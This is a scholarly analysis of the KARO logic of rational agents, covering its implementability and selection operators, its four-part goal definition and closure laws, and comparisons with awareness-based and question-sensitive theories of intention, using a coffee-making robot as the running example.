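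This seems wrong, because the robot does not know which code to enter and so cannot follow the plan. Nor does it learn which one by checking a condition in KARO. Van Linder and colleagues let an agent confirm any true formula, whether or not the agent knows it. They defend this as a matter of taste, since people do not usually perform confirmations. They also call their definition of ability for conditional actions "too obvious and natural to be questioned". The locker example seems a good reason to question it, because they want abilities to be reliable, and a robot that has to guess which branch to take is not reliable.

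Their own results make the problem clearer. An agent Can achieve ψ by confirming φ only if it knows that φ and ψ are both true. The robot does not know p or ¬p, so it Can neither confirm p and then enter 1 nor confirm ¬p and then enter 2. Yet every successful run of the conditional action is one of these two sequences. Van Linder and colleagues also prove that if an agent knows the condition is true, it Can achieve an outcome with the conditional action exactly when it Can achieve that outcome with the "then" part. They take this as a sign that their agents are rational, which seems fair, but the result does not cover an agent that does not know whether the condition is true.

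The same problem arises beyond the locker example. Conditions in KARO can be about practical possibility, so another plan for the robot is "if entering 1 would open the locker, enter 1; otherwise enter 2". A plan like this exists whenever the agent knows that φ is implementable and there is a finite list of action sequences such that, in each state the agent considers possible, at least one of them works. The agent goes through the list and carries out the first sequence that would work. In a model with finitely many states, K◇φ therefore implies Can(α, φ) for some action α. In such models, Can no longer distinguishes an agent that knows how to achieve φ from one that knows only that there is a way. KARO defines intention using Can, so the problem affects intentions too.

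One remedy is to allow only conditions about what the agent knows. Under the plan "if the robot knows that the code is 1, enter 1; otherwise enter 2", a robot that doesn't know the code enters 2 in both states. This jams the lock if the code is 1, so Can is correctly false. If the robot first reads the code from a label, the same plan succeeds whichever code is right. Van der Hoek and colleagues include observation actions in their version of KARO, but as long as conditions are unrestricted, Can holds even if the robot never reads the label.

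### Outcomes the agent does not cause

◇φ requires φ to be true at the end of a plan, but it does not require the agent to make it true. The heating counts as implementable only because it happens to stay on. This case is harmless because what is already true cannot become a goal. Changes that happen by themselves are more of a problem. If it is dark outside and day breaks while the robot is brewing coffee, "It is light outside" is false now and true after brewing, so it is implementable. If the robot also wishes for daylight and selects it, daylight becomes one of its goals, with coffee-making as the plan.

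Van Linder and colleagues deliberately exclude outside causes, so daybreak arguably does not belong in the model. But a model of an office in which only the robot can change anything is not very realistic.

Requiring that ¬φ also be implementable would help a little. This condition excludes the heating, which the robot cannot turn off, and keeps the coffee, but it does not reliably exclude daylight. If sounding the alarm takes a second and brewing takes until dawn, the robot can end up in the dark or in the light, so daylight meets the condition even though the robot controls only how long it waits. ◇ therefore cannot express the control over an outcome that some accounts require for an intention.

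The operator is too strict when several agents contribute. KARO allows any number of agents, but a plan for one agent contains only that agent's actions. Suppose only the robot can unlock the lift's panel and only a technician can do the repair. Together they can get the lift working, but a working lift is not implementable for either of them.

### Automated reasoning

Checking whether ◇φ is true in a given finite model is simple in principle. A program marks the states where φ is true, then repeatedly marks every state from which the agent can reach a marked one in a single step, until there are no more to mark. The difficulty is that the number of states doubles with each independent yes-or-no fact, so thirty facts give more than a billion states.

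Automated reasoning about KARO mostly concerns the harder task of determining whether a formula is true in all models or in none. Schmidt and Tishkovsky wanted a decidable logic, in which a program can always answer this question in finite time. They left out goals, selections and ◇. They think goals and selections could be added later, but they see no clear way to handle ◇ because it quantifies over atomic actions. Goals in the 1997 sense then couldn't be added until ◇ can be handled, since their definition contains it.

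The obstacle seems smaller for an agent with a finite list of actions. Schmidt and Tishkovsky's language includes tests (?), free choice (∪) and repetition any number of times (*). For the coffee robot, ◇φ could be written as:

⟨((A brew)?; brew ∪ (A alarm)?; alarm ∪ (A repair)?; repair)*⟩φ

The formula means that the robot can reach a state where φ is true by repeatedly choosing actions it is able to do. Zero repetitions are allowed, so the formula also holds if φ is already true. Atomic actions in this logic can have several outcomes, so the formula means only that φ might result. With those two qualifications, the decidability proof also covers ◇. The 1997 language cannot express this formula because it has no free choice. Both languages permit an infinite list of actions, but neither can express the formula for such a list because it would have to name every action. Schmidt and Tishkovsky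 expect their logic to be at least as complex as ordinary dynamic logic, where the time needed to decide a formula can grow exponentially with its length. Adding ◇ in this way makes the formulas longer but requires no new method.

*Reasoning about Agents in the KARO Framework* (Hustadt, Dixon and colleagues, 2001) presents two methods for a core of KARO that includes actions, knowledge and wishes. One translates the core into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and the other combines a logic of knowledge with CTL, a logic of branching time. CTL suits ◇ better, because first-order logic cannot in general define "reachable in some finite number of steps", while CTL has an operator for "φ is true at some point on some possible future". If the branches represent what the agent can do, that operator is very close to ◇. *Verification within the KARO Agent Theory* (Hustadt,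 Dixon and colleagues, 2006) again concentrates on a core and suggests ways of covering more of the framework.

The thesis *Deciding Agent Logics* (Hirsch, 2001) proves a stronger result, that KARO is decidable, by translating it into SnS, a logic for describing infinite trees in which every node has n successors. SnS can quantify over sets of nodes, so it can express reachability: a state is reachable if it belongs to every set that contains the starting state and is closed under the agent's possible actions. Hirsch acknowledges that SnS is too complex for practical use, so he extends the translation to WSnS, a variant restricted to finite sets, for which reasoning tools exist.

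Hirsch's result is hard to reconcile with Schmidt and Tishkovsky's remark that nobody knew whether the whole of KARO could be formalised as a logical system. If a logic is decidable, a program can recognise its valid formulas, so one could formalise the logic by taking all of them as axioms. Hirsch's "KARO" is therefore probably smaller than the full framework.

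## The selection operator and the act of selecting

The coffee robot wishes for many things and can bring about some of them, but neither fact determines what it will pursue. KARO leaves that to a list. For every agent and every state, the model contains a set of formulas that the agent has selected, and the selection operator C depends on nothing else:

Cφ is true in a state s if and only if φ is on the agent's list in s.

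C depends on how φ is written, whereas W and ◇ depend on which states make φ true. "Coffee is ready and the heating is on" and "the heating is on and coffee is ready" are true in exactly the same states, so an agent that wishes for one wishes for the other. But they are different formulas, so the list may contain only one of them. It may also contain φ and "if φ then ψ" without ψ, contain both φ and ¬φ, or be empty. C therefore obeys none of the seven closure laws, and van Linder and colleagues use this to exempt goals from most of them.

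The model does not restrict the entries either, except that they must be formulas about facts, knowledge, actions and abilities. A modeller can put h on the robot's initial list even if the heating is already on. The robot itself can add an entry only by performing an action.

### What it takes to select a wish

That action is "select φ". Like brewing coffee, it has an opportunity, an ability and a result:

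- The agent has the opportunity to select φ exactly when it wishes for φ.
- The agent is able to select φ exactly when φ is false and implementable.
- If the agent selects φ, then φ joins its list in the current state, and the agent stays in that state.

For the robot with a single desirable state, this gives the following results:

| Formula | Opportunity to select it? | Ability to select it? |
|---|---|---|
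| c (coffee is ready) | yes | yes |
| m (there is a mess) | yes | yes |
| h (the heating is on) | yes | no, because it is already true |
| r (the lift is in working order) | yes | no, because the robot cannot bring it about |
| a (the alarm is sounding) | no, because the robot does not wish for it | yes |
| r ∨ a | yes | yes |

The last row is a problem. The robot wishes for "the lift works or the alarm is sounding" because the lift works in its only desirable state. The formula is currently false, and the robot can make it true by setting off the alarm, so it can select the formula, although it doesn't have to. The robot wishes the alarm to be silent, but if it selects the formula, it can achieve the resulting goal only by making the alarm sound. Adding more desirable states does not help as long as the lift works in all of them. Van Linder and colleagues tolerate this kind of weakening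 in wishes because wishes are passive, but a single selection makes the weakened wish active.

Van Linder and colleagues could have put all three conditions into the opportunity. They divide the conditions because they think only the range of options restricts a choice, and here the options are the agent's wishes. They compare the other two conditions to a "built-in aversion" to choosing what is already true or out of reach.

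The division has a technical advantage, which is that the logic can describe a pointless selection. If h had to be false for the robot to have the opportunity to select it, selecting h would lead to no state at all, and [do(select h)]φ would be true for every φ. Under the actual definition the outcome is definite: h would be on the list and would not be a goal. Van Linder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever an agent is unable to select a formula. They also prove an equivalence, in which ⊤ stands for any logical truth:

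PracPoss(select φ, ⊤) ↔ ⟨do(select φ)⟩Goal φ

The left side means that the agent has both the opportunity and the ability to select φ, so φ is wished for, false and implementable. Selecting φ doesn't change these three facts and adds the fourth condition for a goal, that φ is on the list. An agent can therefore turn a formula into a goal by selecting it if and only if the selection is practically possible.

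The division fits less well with KARO's general account, in which ability belongs to the agent and opportunity to its circumstances. For selecting, these roles are nearly reversed, since the robot's wishes provide the opportunity and the state of the building helps determine the ability. If someone switches the heating off, the robot becomes able to select h, although nothing about the robot has changed.

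An aversion should also depend on what the agent knows, but this one depends on what is true. Suppose the robot that cannot see into its water tank also has no way to refill it. The robot is able to select coffee if there is water, but not if the tank is empty. Since it cannot tell whether there is water, it does not know whether it is able to select coffee. A person would just decide on coffee and find out. KARO could allow this by making an agent unable to select φ only when it knows that φ is true or knows that φ is out of reach. But some selections would then fail to produce a goal, and the equivalence above would no longer hold.

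### What selecting leaves unchanged

Van Linder and colleagues prove that selecting a formula changes as little as possible. Every formula about facts, knowledge, actions and abilities keeps its truth value in every state, and so do all wishes and all statements about implementability. They conclude that selection avoids the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged. The result is unsurprising, since the truth clauses for these formulas don't involve the list.

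Selecting a wish changes neither the agent's wishes nor their implementability, so one selection never prevents another, a consequence that van Linder and colleagues do not mention. The robot with enough power for coffee or a warm building, but not both, can still select a warm building after selecting coffee. Van Linder and colleagues introduced selection partly because an agent's wishes may exceed its resources, yet the robot can select every wish it could fulfil individually, even if it could not fulfil them all together. If it prefers coffee to heating, it can show this only by leaving heating unselected, and nothing in the definition guides that choice.

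In another respect the change seems too small, because selecting φ alters the list in the current state only. If the coffee machine is unplugged, the robot can select coffee and then plug the machine in, which takes it to a new state with its own list. Unless the modeller also put c on that list, coffee stops being a goal before the robot has finished its plan to get it. Selecting φ also leaves unchanged the lists in states that the robot cannot tell apart from the current one, which affects whether it knows its own goals.

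The 1997 language has special actions for selecting, committing and undoing a commitment, but none of them removes a formula from the list. The version by Meyer and colleagues has an action for revising beliefs, but it has no selections to revise. A robot that selects coffee and then changes its mind keeps c on its list for as long as it remains in that state. Coffee can stop being a goal there only if one of the other conditions fails, and further selecting cannot cause that.

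An action of deselecting φ would be easy to define as removing φ from the current list, and the proof of minimal change would still hold. It is harder to say when an agent should be able to perform it. If the agent can deselect at any time, selecting φ does not commit it to anything, but if it can deselect only what is already true or unachievable, the action adds very little, because such a formula is not a goal anyway.

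### Awareness sets

Logicians had already used lists of formulas to deal with the closure of belief. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, presented a logic in which, roughly, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the standard version of the approach, each state contains an arbitrary set of formulas of which the agent is aware. An agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all the states it considers possible, as usual, and explicitly believes a formula if it implicitly believes it and is also aware of it:

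explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness

Implicit belief still obeys the closure laws, but explicit belief does not, since the awareness set may leave out any consequence.

A similar approach works for some cases of wanting. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün 2025) gives the example of someone who intends to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid food that contains cysteine, because they have no idea what cysteine is. The diet rules out cysteine because it comes from animal products, but the person is unaware of the concept and so cannot intend anything about it.

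Van Linder and colleagues describe the selection list as a kind of awareness of the agent's wishes. We get the core of their definition of a goal by replacing implicit belief with wishing, and awareness with selection. The comparison also supports their relaxed attitude to the closure of W, because logicians who use awareness sets do not usually mind that implicit belief is closed under consequence.

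Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, compute an agent's awareness set from its belief base, so the set does not have to be arbitrary. The modeller has to specify what the agent explicitly believes, and what it is aware of follows from that.

### Foreseen but not intended

Khaitovich and Özgün think that awareness cannot solve the side-effect problem for intention, because people are often aware of consequences they do not intend. The dental patient knows about the pain but does not intend it. Leaving "there is pain" out of the patient's awareness set would produce the right list of intentions, but it would falsely represent the patient as unaware of the pain.

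Their own examples are harder than the usual one because the intended outcome and the side effect are equivalent. In the first, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, but treatment lowers the risk to 50%. When he agrees to the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth but does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, although he knows that each entails the other.

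In the second example, a monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. A citizen who wants to stay out of trouble intends to pay her taxes. She pays them in exactly the states where they fund ceremonies, and she knows this, but she need not intend to fund ceremonies.

Khaitovich and Özgün explain both cases with a control condition, under which someone can intend an outcome only if they believe they control it. The patient controls the reduction in risk, because he can accept the treatment, but he does not control the remaining 50% risk. The citizen controls whether she pays, but not what the monarch does with the money.

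This depends on a demanding notion of control. If control has its ordinary causal sense of being able to make a difference, the citizen and the patient control the side effects as well. The citizen can prevent her taxes from funding a ceremony by refusing to pay them, and the patient can make sure that his risk is not 50% by refusing treatment, which would raise it to 100%. Khaitovich and Özgün point to more recent accounts, on which agents control an outcome only if their actions are central to explaining why it comes about. On these accounts, the monarch's habits explain the ceremonies, and the citizen's payment explains why her taxes are paid. That seems to fit the tax example fairly well. It is less clear that the two descriptions of the patient's chances have different explanations, and that example may be more about how people frame risks than about control.

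### Intentions as answers to a decision problem

Khaitovich and Özgün build on an account by Beddor and Goldstein (2023), in *A question-sensitive theory of intention*. On this view, a person forms an intention in answer to the practical question "What to do?". Beddor and Goldstein represent that question as a decision problem, which divides the possible states into separate cells, one for each course of action under consideration. An agent intends p if two conditions hold:

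1. p is true in every state compatible with what the agent intends.
2. The states where p is true make up one cell of the decision problem, or several cells taken together.

The first condition has the same form as the clause for W. The second excludes outcomes that the agent is not deciding about.

The main example is Carol, who intends to get drunk. She knows that she has to buy alcohol first and that she will have a hangover afterwards. Her decision problem has four cells, one for each combination of buying or not buying and drinking or not drinking. "Carol drinks" and "Carol buys alcohol" each cover a different pair of cells, so she can intend both. "Carol has a hangover" does not match any combination of cells, so she does not intend it, even though she has one in every state compatible with her intentions.

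The result depends on what goes into the decision problem, which Beddor and Goldstein restrict in two ways. First, an option belongs there only if the agent believes it might be under her control, so the police can intend to arrest whoever committed a murder without intending that there was a murder. Second, if the agent is deciding about p and believes an action is a necessary means to p, the decision problem must also cover that action. They also require the states compatible with an agent's intentions to be compatible with her beliefs. Together, these requirements commit Carol to intending the means to her end but not its side effects.

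Beddor and Goldstein then consider a more reflective carouser, who thinks about the hangover while deciding and goes out anyway. She does not seem to intend the hangover any more than Carol does, so a decision problem cannot include everything the agent considers. They suggest including only the acts that the agent believes will help to cause what she wants, all things considered. This keeps buying and drinking but excludes the hangover. They present this as one possible restriction, and their semantics does not depend on it.

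Khaitovich and Özgün argue that dividing up the states is still too coarse. "Her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go towards ceremonies" are true in the same states, so any set of cells that covers one also covers the other, and the citizen would have to intend both or neither. In another of their examples, a customer asks a clerk for a ticket for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but intends only to hand over the ticket with the right number. Because the number determines the platform and the time, a decision problem about train numbers also covers those.

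Their alternative treats decision problems as basic objects rather than as divisions of the states. The model specifies, for each atomic sentence, which problems it would help to solve. An agent intends φ if φ is true in every state compatible with its intentions and would help to solve the agent's current problem. Two atomic sentences can be true in the same states while only one would help to solve the problem, so the citizen can intend to pay her taxes without intending to fund ceremonies. Khaitovich and Özgün give a complete set of axioms for this logic. Intentions are consistent, and an agent intends "φ and ψ" exactly when it intends φ and intends ψ. An agent also intends the necessary consequences of its intentions if they would help to solve the same problem.

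The result is similar to an awareness set. Under their definitions, a compound formula helps to solve a decision problem exactly when all its atomic parts do. A decision problem therefore amounts to a list of atomic sentences, and a formula helps to solve it if all the formula's atomic parts are on the list. In the completeness proof they build decision problems as sets of atomic sentences, and they note the similarity to awareness sets. Their approach improves on awareness in what the list represents and in the rule that extends it to compound formulas.

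Under this rule, preparing for a side effect can turn it into something the agent intends, which seems wrong. Suppose the dental patient intends to have the treatment, knows that it will hurt, and intends that if there is pain, he takes a painkiller. Since that conditional contains "there is pain", pain now belongs to his decision problem. There is also pain in every state compatible with his intentions, so he intends the pain. Beddor and Goldstein face a similar problem once they refine their account to handle compound sentences, because they must say either that the patient intends the pain or that he does not intend the conditional.

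### Choice without a principle

Khaitovich and Özgün direct their objection to awareness at a 1996 Utrecht paper. The 1997 list has the same mathematical form, but it records what the agent has chosen, and a patient who knows all about the pain can still leave it off the list. So the objection does not apply to the 1997 version as it stands, although van Linder and colleagues make it easy to raise by comparing selection to awareness.

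Khaitovich and Özgün's second objection is to a 2007 theory of intention revision that van der Hoek co-authored. The theory restricts closure with arbitrary rules of practical reasoning, which they say can block virtually any inference, including good ones. This objection applies more strongly to KARO's list, which has no rules at all. KARO can represent a patient who selects "I have a 50% chance of keeping my teeth" but not "I have a 50% chance of losing them". However, both formulas are true in the same states, so if he can select one, he can select the other, and the logic equally allows a patient who selects only the second. KARO therefore doesn't explain why the first patient's selection is the right one.

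Some useful inferences also fail in KARO. Beddor and Goldstein observe that it sounds irrational to intend to ski at Zermatt and Chamonix this winter without intending to ski at Chamonix. They refine their account so that a decision problem that covers "p and q" also covers p and q separately. In KARO, an agent can select "p and q" without selecting either p or q, or select both p and q separately without selecting "p and q".

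Adding these inferences to KARO would not be simple, because they conflict with its conditions for selecting. In the original model, the robot can select "coffee is ready and the heating is on", which is false and implementable, but it cannot select "the heating is on", which is already true. When there is enough power for only one of the two, the robot can select coffee and a warm building separately but not together, because the combination is not implementable. The step from separate intentions to a combined one is also disputed. Beddor and Goldstein accept it but mention a counterexample from Goldstein's earlier work, in which a skier intends to visit each of fifteen resorts but, knowing that she often plans too much, does not intend to visit all of them.

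A weaker principle would avoid these conflicts. Under it, selecting a formula would also add to the list every logically equivalent formula with the same atomic sentences. Equivalent formulas are wished for, false and implementable in the same states, so the agent could have selected any of them. Selecting "coffee and heating" would then also add "heating and coffee", while the patient's two descriptions of his chances would stay separate as long as the language treats them as different atomic sentences. The logic of Khaitovich and Özgün already treats such rewordings alike, and van Linder and colleagues see little harm in closure under equivalence. The main drawback would be computational, since checking whether an agent has selected a formula would require a test for equivalence, whereas KARO now requires only a lookup.

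## The goal definition and the work of its four conditions

KARO defines a goal by joining the operators W, ◇ and C and adding that the formula is false:

Goal φ = Wφ ∧ ¬φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ Cφ

An agent has φ as a goal when it wishes for φ, φ is not yet true, it has a plan that would make φ true, and φ is on its list. "Goal" is therefore an abbreviation for these four conditions, and the model contains nothing for goals beyond what the conditions already need.

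Van Linder and colleagues reject a shorter definition, in which a goal is simply a selected wish, Wφ ∧ Cφ. An agent may wish for and select formulas that are already true or out of reach, and this definition would count them as goals.

The coffee robot's list contains c and h. Suppose the modeller now adds r and a as well:

| Formula | Wish (W)? | Not yet true? | Implementable (◇)? | Selected (C)? | Goal? |
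|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (coffee is ready) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| m (there is a mess) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| h (the heating is on) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| r (the lift is in working order) | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| a (the alarm is sounding) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only coffee is a goal. Each of the other formulas fails exactly one condition, different for each formula, so no condition follows from the other three. Under the shorter definition, h and r would also be goals. Under the original list, coffee is still the only goal, but r and a each fail two conditions.

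### Changing the models or changing the definition

Van Linder and colleagues describe two ways to repair the shorter definition. The first is to restrict the models so that the list in each state contains only formulas that are false and implementable there, in which case a goal could be defined as a selected wish. The second is to keep the models unchanged and add the two missing conditions to the definition. They regard both as equally workable and pursue the second. Van der Hoek and colleagues, who give the same four-part definition, remark only that adding the conditions is easy.

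The two repairs give the same results for goals. If we delete from each list in any model the formulas that are already true or out of reach, the new model meets the restriction. Its facts, wishes and plans stay the same, because none of them depends on the lists. The agent's selected wishes in the new model are exactly its goals in the old one.

They differ when an agent selects a wish. The robot wishes for heating, so it has the opportunity to select h even while the heating is on, but the restricted models exclude the resulting list. To keep selection within those models, van Linder and colleagues would have to block it whenever the formula is true or out of reach, which would make false their own result that agents have the opportunity to select all their wishes.

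The longer definition is also more convenient for the modeller, because the same list can be used in every state. Before the robot brews coffee, c is on the list and false, so coffee is a goal. Brewing makes c true, so coffee is no longer a goal, even if c stays on the list. With restricted models, the modeller would have to supply a different list after every action that fulfils a selected wish or makes one unreachable.

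### The closure laws for goals

Six of the seven closure laws hold for wishes, and van Linder and colleagues want goals to be free of them. They state that the goal operator violates LO1 to LO6 and satisfies only LO7. Five of the six do fail, and the coffee robot provides most of the counterexamples:

- **LO2 (every logical truth is a goal):** this fails because a goal must be false. In fact no logical truth is ever a goal, so the transference problem cannot arise. A contradiction is never a goal either, because no plan can make one true.
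- **LO3 (logical consequences of a goal are goals) and LO6 (weakening):** "coffee or a mess" follows from "coffee", but it is not on the list. "Coffee or heating" also follows, and it would not be a goal even if the robot had selected it, because the heating is already on.
- **LO4 (equivalent formulas):** the list contains c but not "c and c". Only the list can make a difference here, since equivalent formulas agree on the other three conditions.
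- **LO5 (combining):** when the heating is off and there is only enough power for one of the two, coffee and heating can each be a goal, but "coffee and heating" cannot, because it is not implementable.

LO1, by contrast, holds for goals. Under LO1, if φ and "if φ then ψ" are both goals, then ψ is a goal too. Van Linder and colleagues argue that this can fail because the list may contain the first two formulas without the third, but formulas on the list are not always goals. If φ is a goal, φ is false, which makes "if φ then ψ" true, and a formula that is already true cannot be a goal. The two premises of LO1 are therefore never true together, so LO1 cannot fail. The mistake does no harm, since a law whose premises are never true cannot give an agent an unwanted goal.

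It does mean that LO1 cannot be used to test for side effects. Van Linder and colleagues have another result that looks more suitable, which is that goals are not closed under known implication. The following formula is not valid:

K(φ → ψ) → (Goal φ → Goal ψ)

The proof takes a goal φ and a logical truth ψ. The agent knows "if φ then ψ" because it knows every logical truth, but ψ cannot be a goal.

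The proof is correct, but it does not show much about side effects either. An agent that knows φ is false also knows "if φ then ψ" for every ψ. If goals were closed under known implication, an agent that knew one of its goals was unfulfilled would therefore have every formula as a goal, including "there is no coffee" when its goal is coffee. This consequence makes the closure law undesirable, but the dental patient's problem is a different one, about what will be true after the treatment.

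The coffee robot gives a better test. It has no plan that leads to coffee without a mess, so □(c → m) is true: whatever the robot does, if there is coffee there will be a mess. If the robot can tell its present state from every other, it also knows this:

K□(c → m) ∧ Goal c ∧ ¬Goal m

The robot has coffee as a goal and foresees the mess, but does not have the mess as a goal. KARO therefore allows an agent to foresee a side effect without aiming at it. As the table shows, only the selection condition excludes the mess, which meets the other three.

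### Goals that conflict

LO7 is the law that φ and ¬φ are never both goals. It holds because either φ or ¬φ is true in any given state, and a formula that is true in a state is not a goal there. Van Linder and colleagues take the law to mean that an agent's goals are consistent, which they call highly desirable.

The proof uses only the condition that a goal is not yet true, not those about what the agent wishes for, can do or has chosen. LO7 would therefore also hold for an operator that meant "φ is false". LO7 rules out a pair of goals only when one is the negation of the other, so it does not exclude the many pairs that conflict in other ways.

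Some goals are logically incompatible with each other. "There is coffee and the alarm is sounding" and "there is coffee and the alarm is silent" cannot both be true, but both are false while there is no coffee. The robot can bring about either by brewing coffee and then sounding the alarm or leaving it alone. If it wishes for both and selects both, both are goals, and LO7 is still satisfied.

The wish condition keeps an agent's goals logically consistent as long as the agent finds at least one state desirable. Every goal is a wish, and a wish is true in every desirable state, so all the agent's goals are true together in any such state. An agent that finds no state desirable wishes for everything, so its goals can be logically incompatible.

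The consistency of goals therefore depends on W, and LO7 contributes very little. The modeller could guarantee consistent goals by always requiring at least one desirable state, but this would rule out the contradictory wishes that van Linder and colleagues want to allow. Another option is to add a fifth condition to the definition, ¬W¬φ, meaning that the agent does not also wish for the opposite. This permits contradictory wishes and makes goals consistent, but an agent with even one pair of contradictory wishes would have no goals, because it wishes for the opposite of everything. For example, someone who wishes both to stay in and to go out could not have the goal of making dinner.

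Practical conflicts can arise even when the set of desirable states is not empty. The robot that is short of power can wish for both coffee and heating and select both. Both are then goals, because none of the four conditions rules out such a conflict.

The conflict disappears once the robot acts. If it brews coffee, it uses up the power and heating is no longer implementable, so heating stops being a goal even if h is still on the list. If it heats the building first, coffee stops being a goal in the same way. The definition ensures that the robot does not keep pursuing what it can no longer have, but it does not require the robot to choose between the two goals, or consider what it would lose, before it acts.

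LO7 is also too strict in some cases. Suppose an office is stuffy, its window is shut, and the robot should open the window for a while and then shut it. "The window is open" can be a goal now, but "the window is shut" cannot, because it is already true. After the robot opens the window, "the window is shut" can become a goal if the wishes and the list in the new state allow it. At the start, however, this robot has the same goal as one that would leave the window open all night.

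A KARO goal describes only a single state and does not mention time. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) use a broader notion from agent programming, in which a goal represents the ways the agent would prefer events to unfold and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. They write such goals in a temporal logic. "The window is open at some point" and "the window is shut at some later point" are then compatible, and a single goal can consistently contain both in the right order.

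### The handbook's goals without selection

The definition in Meyer and colleagues has only three conditions. With G for their goal operator and W for what they call desire, it is:

Gφ = ¬φ ∧ Wφ ∧ ◇φ

Only selection kept the mess from being one of the robot's goals. Without it, only the first three columns of the table matter. The robot wishes for a mess, there is none yet, and the robot can make one, so Gm is true. Coffee is a goal for the same reasons, so the definition no longer distinguishes between the two.

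Logical side effects return as well. Suppose φ → ψ is valid, φ is a goal, and ψ is false. Then:

1. The agent wishes for ψ, because it wishes for φ and wishes are closed under logical consequence.
2. ψ is implementable, because any plan that ends with φ true also ends with ψ true.
3. ψ is not yet true, by assumption.

These are the three conditions for Gψ, so whenever φ → ψ is valid,

(Gφ ∧ ¬ψ) → Gψ

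An agent's goals therefore include every formula that follows logically from a goal and is not yet true. This argument fails under the 1997 definition because the three steps do not show that ψ is on the list. With only the three conditions, LO4 also holds, since equivalent formulas meet them in the same states. LO2 still fails because a goal must be false, and LO5 fails because two implementable formulas may not be implementable together.

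Adding a desirable state with a clean counter removes the mess from the robot's goals, as it did from its wishes, but it does not remove strictly logical consequences. If coffee is a goal, so is "there is coffee or the alarm is sounding", because it follows from "there is coffee" and is not yet true. The robot could fulfil this goal by setting off the alarm, which it wishes to keep silent.

The argument works for any action that makes something new true. Let φ be one of the agent's goals and α a practically possible action with some result ψ that is false now. Then "φ or ψ" is also a goal, and the agent can fulfil it by doing α. An agent with even one goal therefore has a goal that almost any action would fulfil. In this version, fulfilling some goal no longer indicates that an action is useful. The simplification is harmless if the modeller considers only a few goals of interest, but not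 if a later definition depends on whether an action serves any goal at all.

The three-part definition does have one advantage, which is that it breaks combined goals into their parts. If "φ and ψ" is a goal, at least one of φ and ψ is still false, and each part that is false is itself a goal:

G(φ ∧ ψ) → (Gφ ∨ Gψ)

If the heating is on and the robot's goal is to have both coffee and heating, then coffee, which is missing, is also a goal, but heating is not. Under the 1997 definition, a robot that has selected only the combination of the two has neither coffee nor heating as a goal.

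An earlier paper from the same group, *Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2007), simplifies KARO in the opposite direction. It uses KARO to describe how emotions such as hope and fear could guide an agent's decisions. It drops the definition of a goal as a selected, implementable and unfulfilled wish and instead includes a set of goals for each agent in the model, so it does not have to model selection and implementability or how they change. Of the original four conditions, this set is closest to C alone.

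Steunebrink and colleagues also restrict which formulas can be goals. A goal must be a consistent combination of one or more basic facts or their negations, joined by "and", such as "there is coffee and there is no mess". This rules out logical truths, contradictions and "or" formulas without further conditions. Rewording also causes less trouble, because they build each goal from an unordered set of basic formulas, so "coffee and heating" is the same goal as "heating and coffee". The restriction lets the agent divide a goal into subgoals and keep track of which it has achieved.

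On the other hand, their goals can be already true or impossible to bring about. They require each goal to be consistent in itself but don't require goals to be consistent with each other, so "there is coffee" and "there is no coffee" can both be goals, and LO7 fails. The agent needs another way to notice that a goal has been achieved or is hopeless, and in their theory emotions partly provide it. When an agent's fear that a plan will fail becomes stronger than its hope that the plan will succeed, the agent may drop the plan and look for another.

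One could combine the two simplifications by applying the three-part definition only to formulas of this restricted kind. "Coffee or the alarm" would no longer be a goal, while combined goals would still break into their parts. The mess would remain a goal whenever every desirable state contained a mess, so the combination would not fully replace selection. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also include selection in their definition, under which an agent has a goal only if it has chosen to put effort into it. They use this requirement to distinguish a goal from a mere description of how a system ought to behave. An agent can satisfy all three of the handbook's conditions without having chosen anything.

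### Keeping something true

Many tasks involve keeping something as it is, such as a building warm or a battery charged. Agent programmers call the aim of such a task a maintenance goal, and they call the aim of bringing about something not yet true an achievement goal. KARO has only achievement goals, so although the coffee robot wishes for heating and has selected it, heating cannot be a goal while the heating is on.

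The handbook version has the same gap, although Meyer and colleagues mention maintenance goals. They describe a psychological theory by Keith Oatley and Jennifer Jenkins in which fear arises when a maintenance goal is under threat and makes the agent restore it before doing anything else. If the heating is on but about to fail, the robot ought to have a maintenance goal of keeping it on. Under the handbook definition, it acquires a goal about heating only once the heating has gone off.

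Removing the condition ¬φ would let heating count as a goal while it is on, but ◇h would still require only that the heating be on at the end of some plan. It could be off for most of the time before then. To keep the building warm, the robot needs a plan during which the heating never goes off, which ◇ cannot express. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues draw the same distinction between goals that concern a single state and goals that concern several. They express an achievement goal as "φ will be true at some time" and a maintenance goal as "φ will always be true".

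They also describe a weaker kind, the reactive maintenance goal, where the agent waits until φ becomes false and then restores it. In their design for agent programs, such a goal is suspended while the agent believes φ and becomes active when the agent believes ¬φ, and the agent never drops it.

KARO can imitate this fairly well. Suppose h is on the robot's list in every state, and the robot always wishes for heating and is always able to switch it on. While the heating is on, h fails the condition ¬φ, so it is not a goal. If the heating goes off, h meets all four conditions and becomes a goal without the robot having to select it again. On this reading, it makes sense for a list to contain something already true, and leaving the lists unrestricted is useful. But the modeller has to put h on all the lists in advance, because an agent's own selection affects only the list in its current state.

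This method cannot handle prevention. Suppose the coffee machine and the heating share a fuse, and brewing would blow it. The robot has coffee as a goal but not heating, so none of its goals gives it a reason not to brew. Heating becomes a goal only afterwards, when the building is cold. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that real maintenance may require an agent to refrain from certain actions, and that their design does not easily represent the reasoning this requires.

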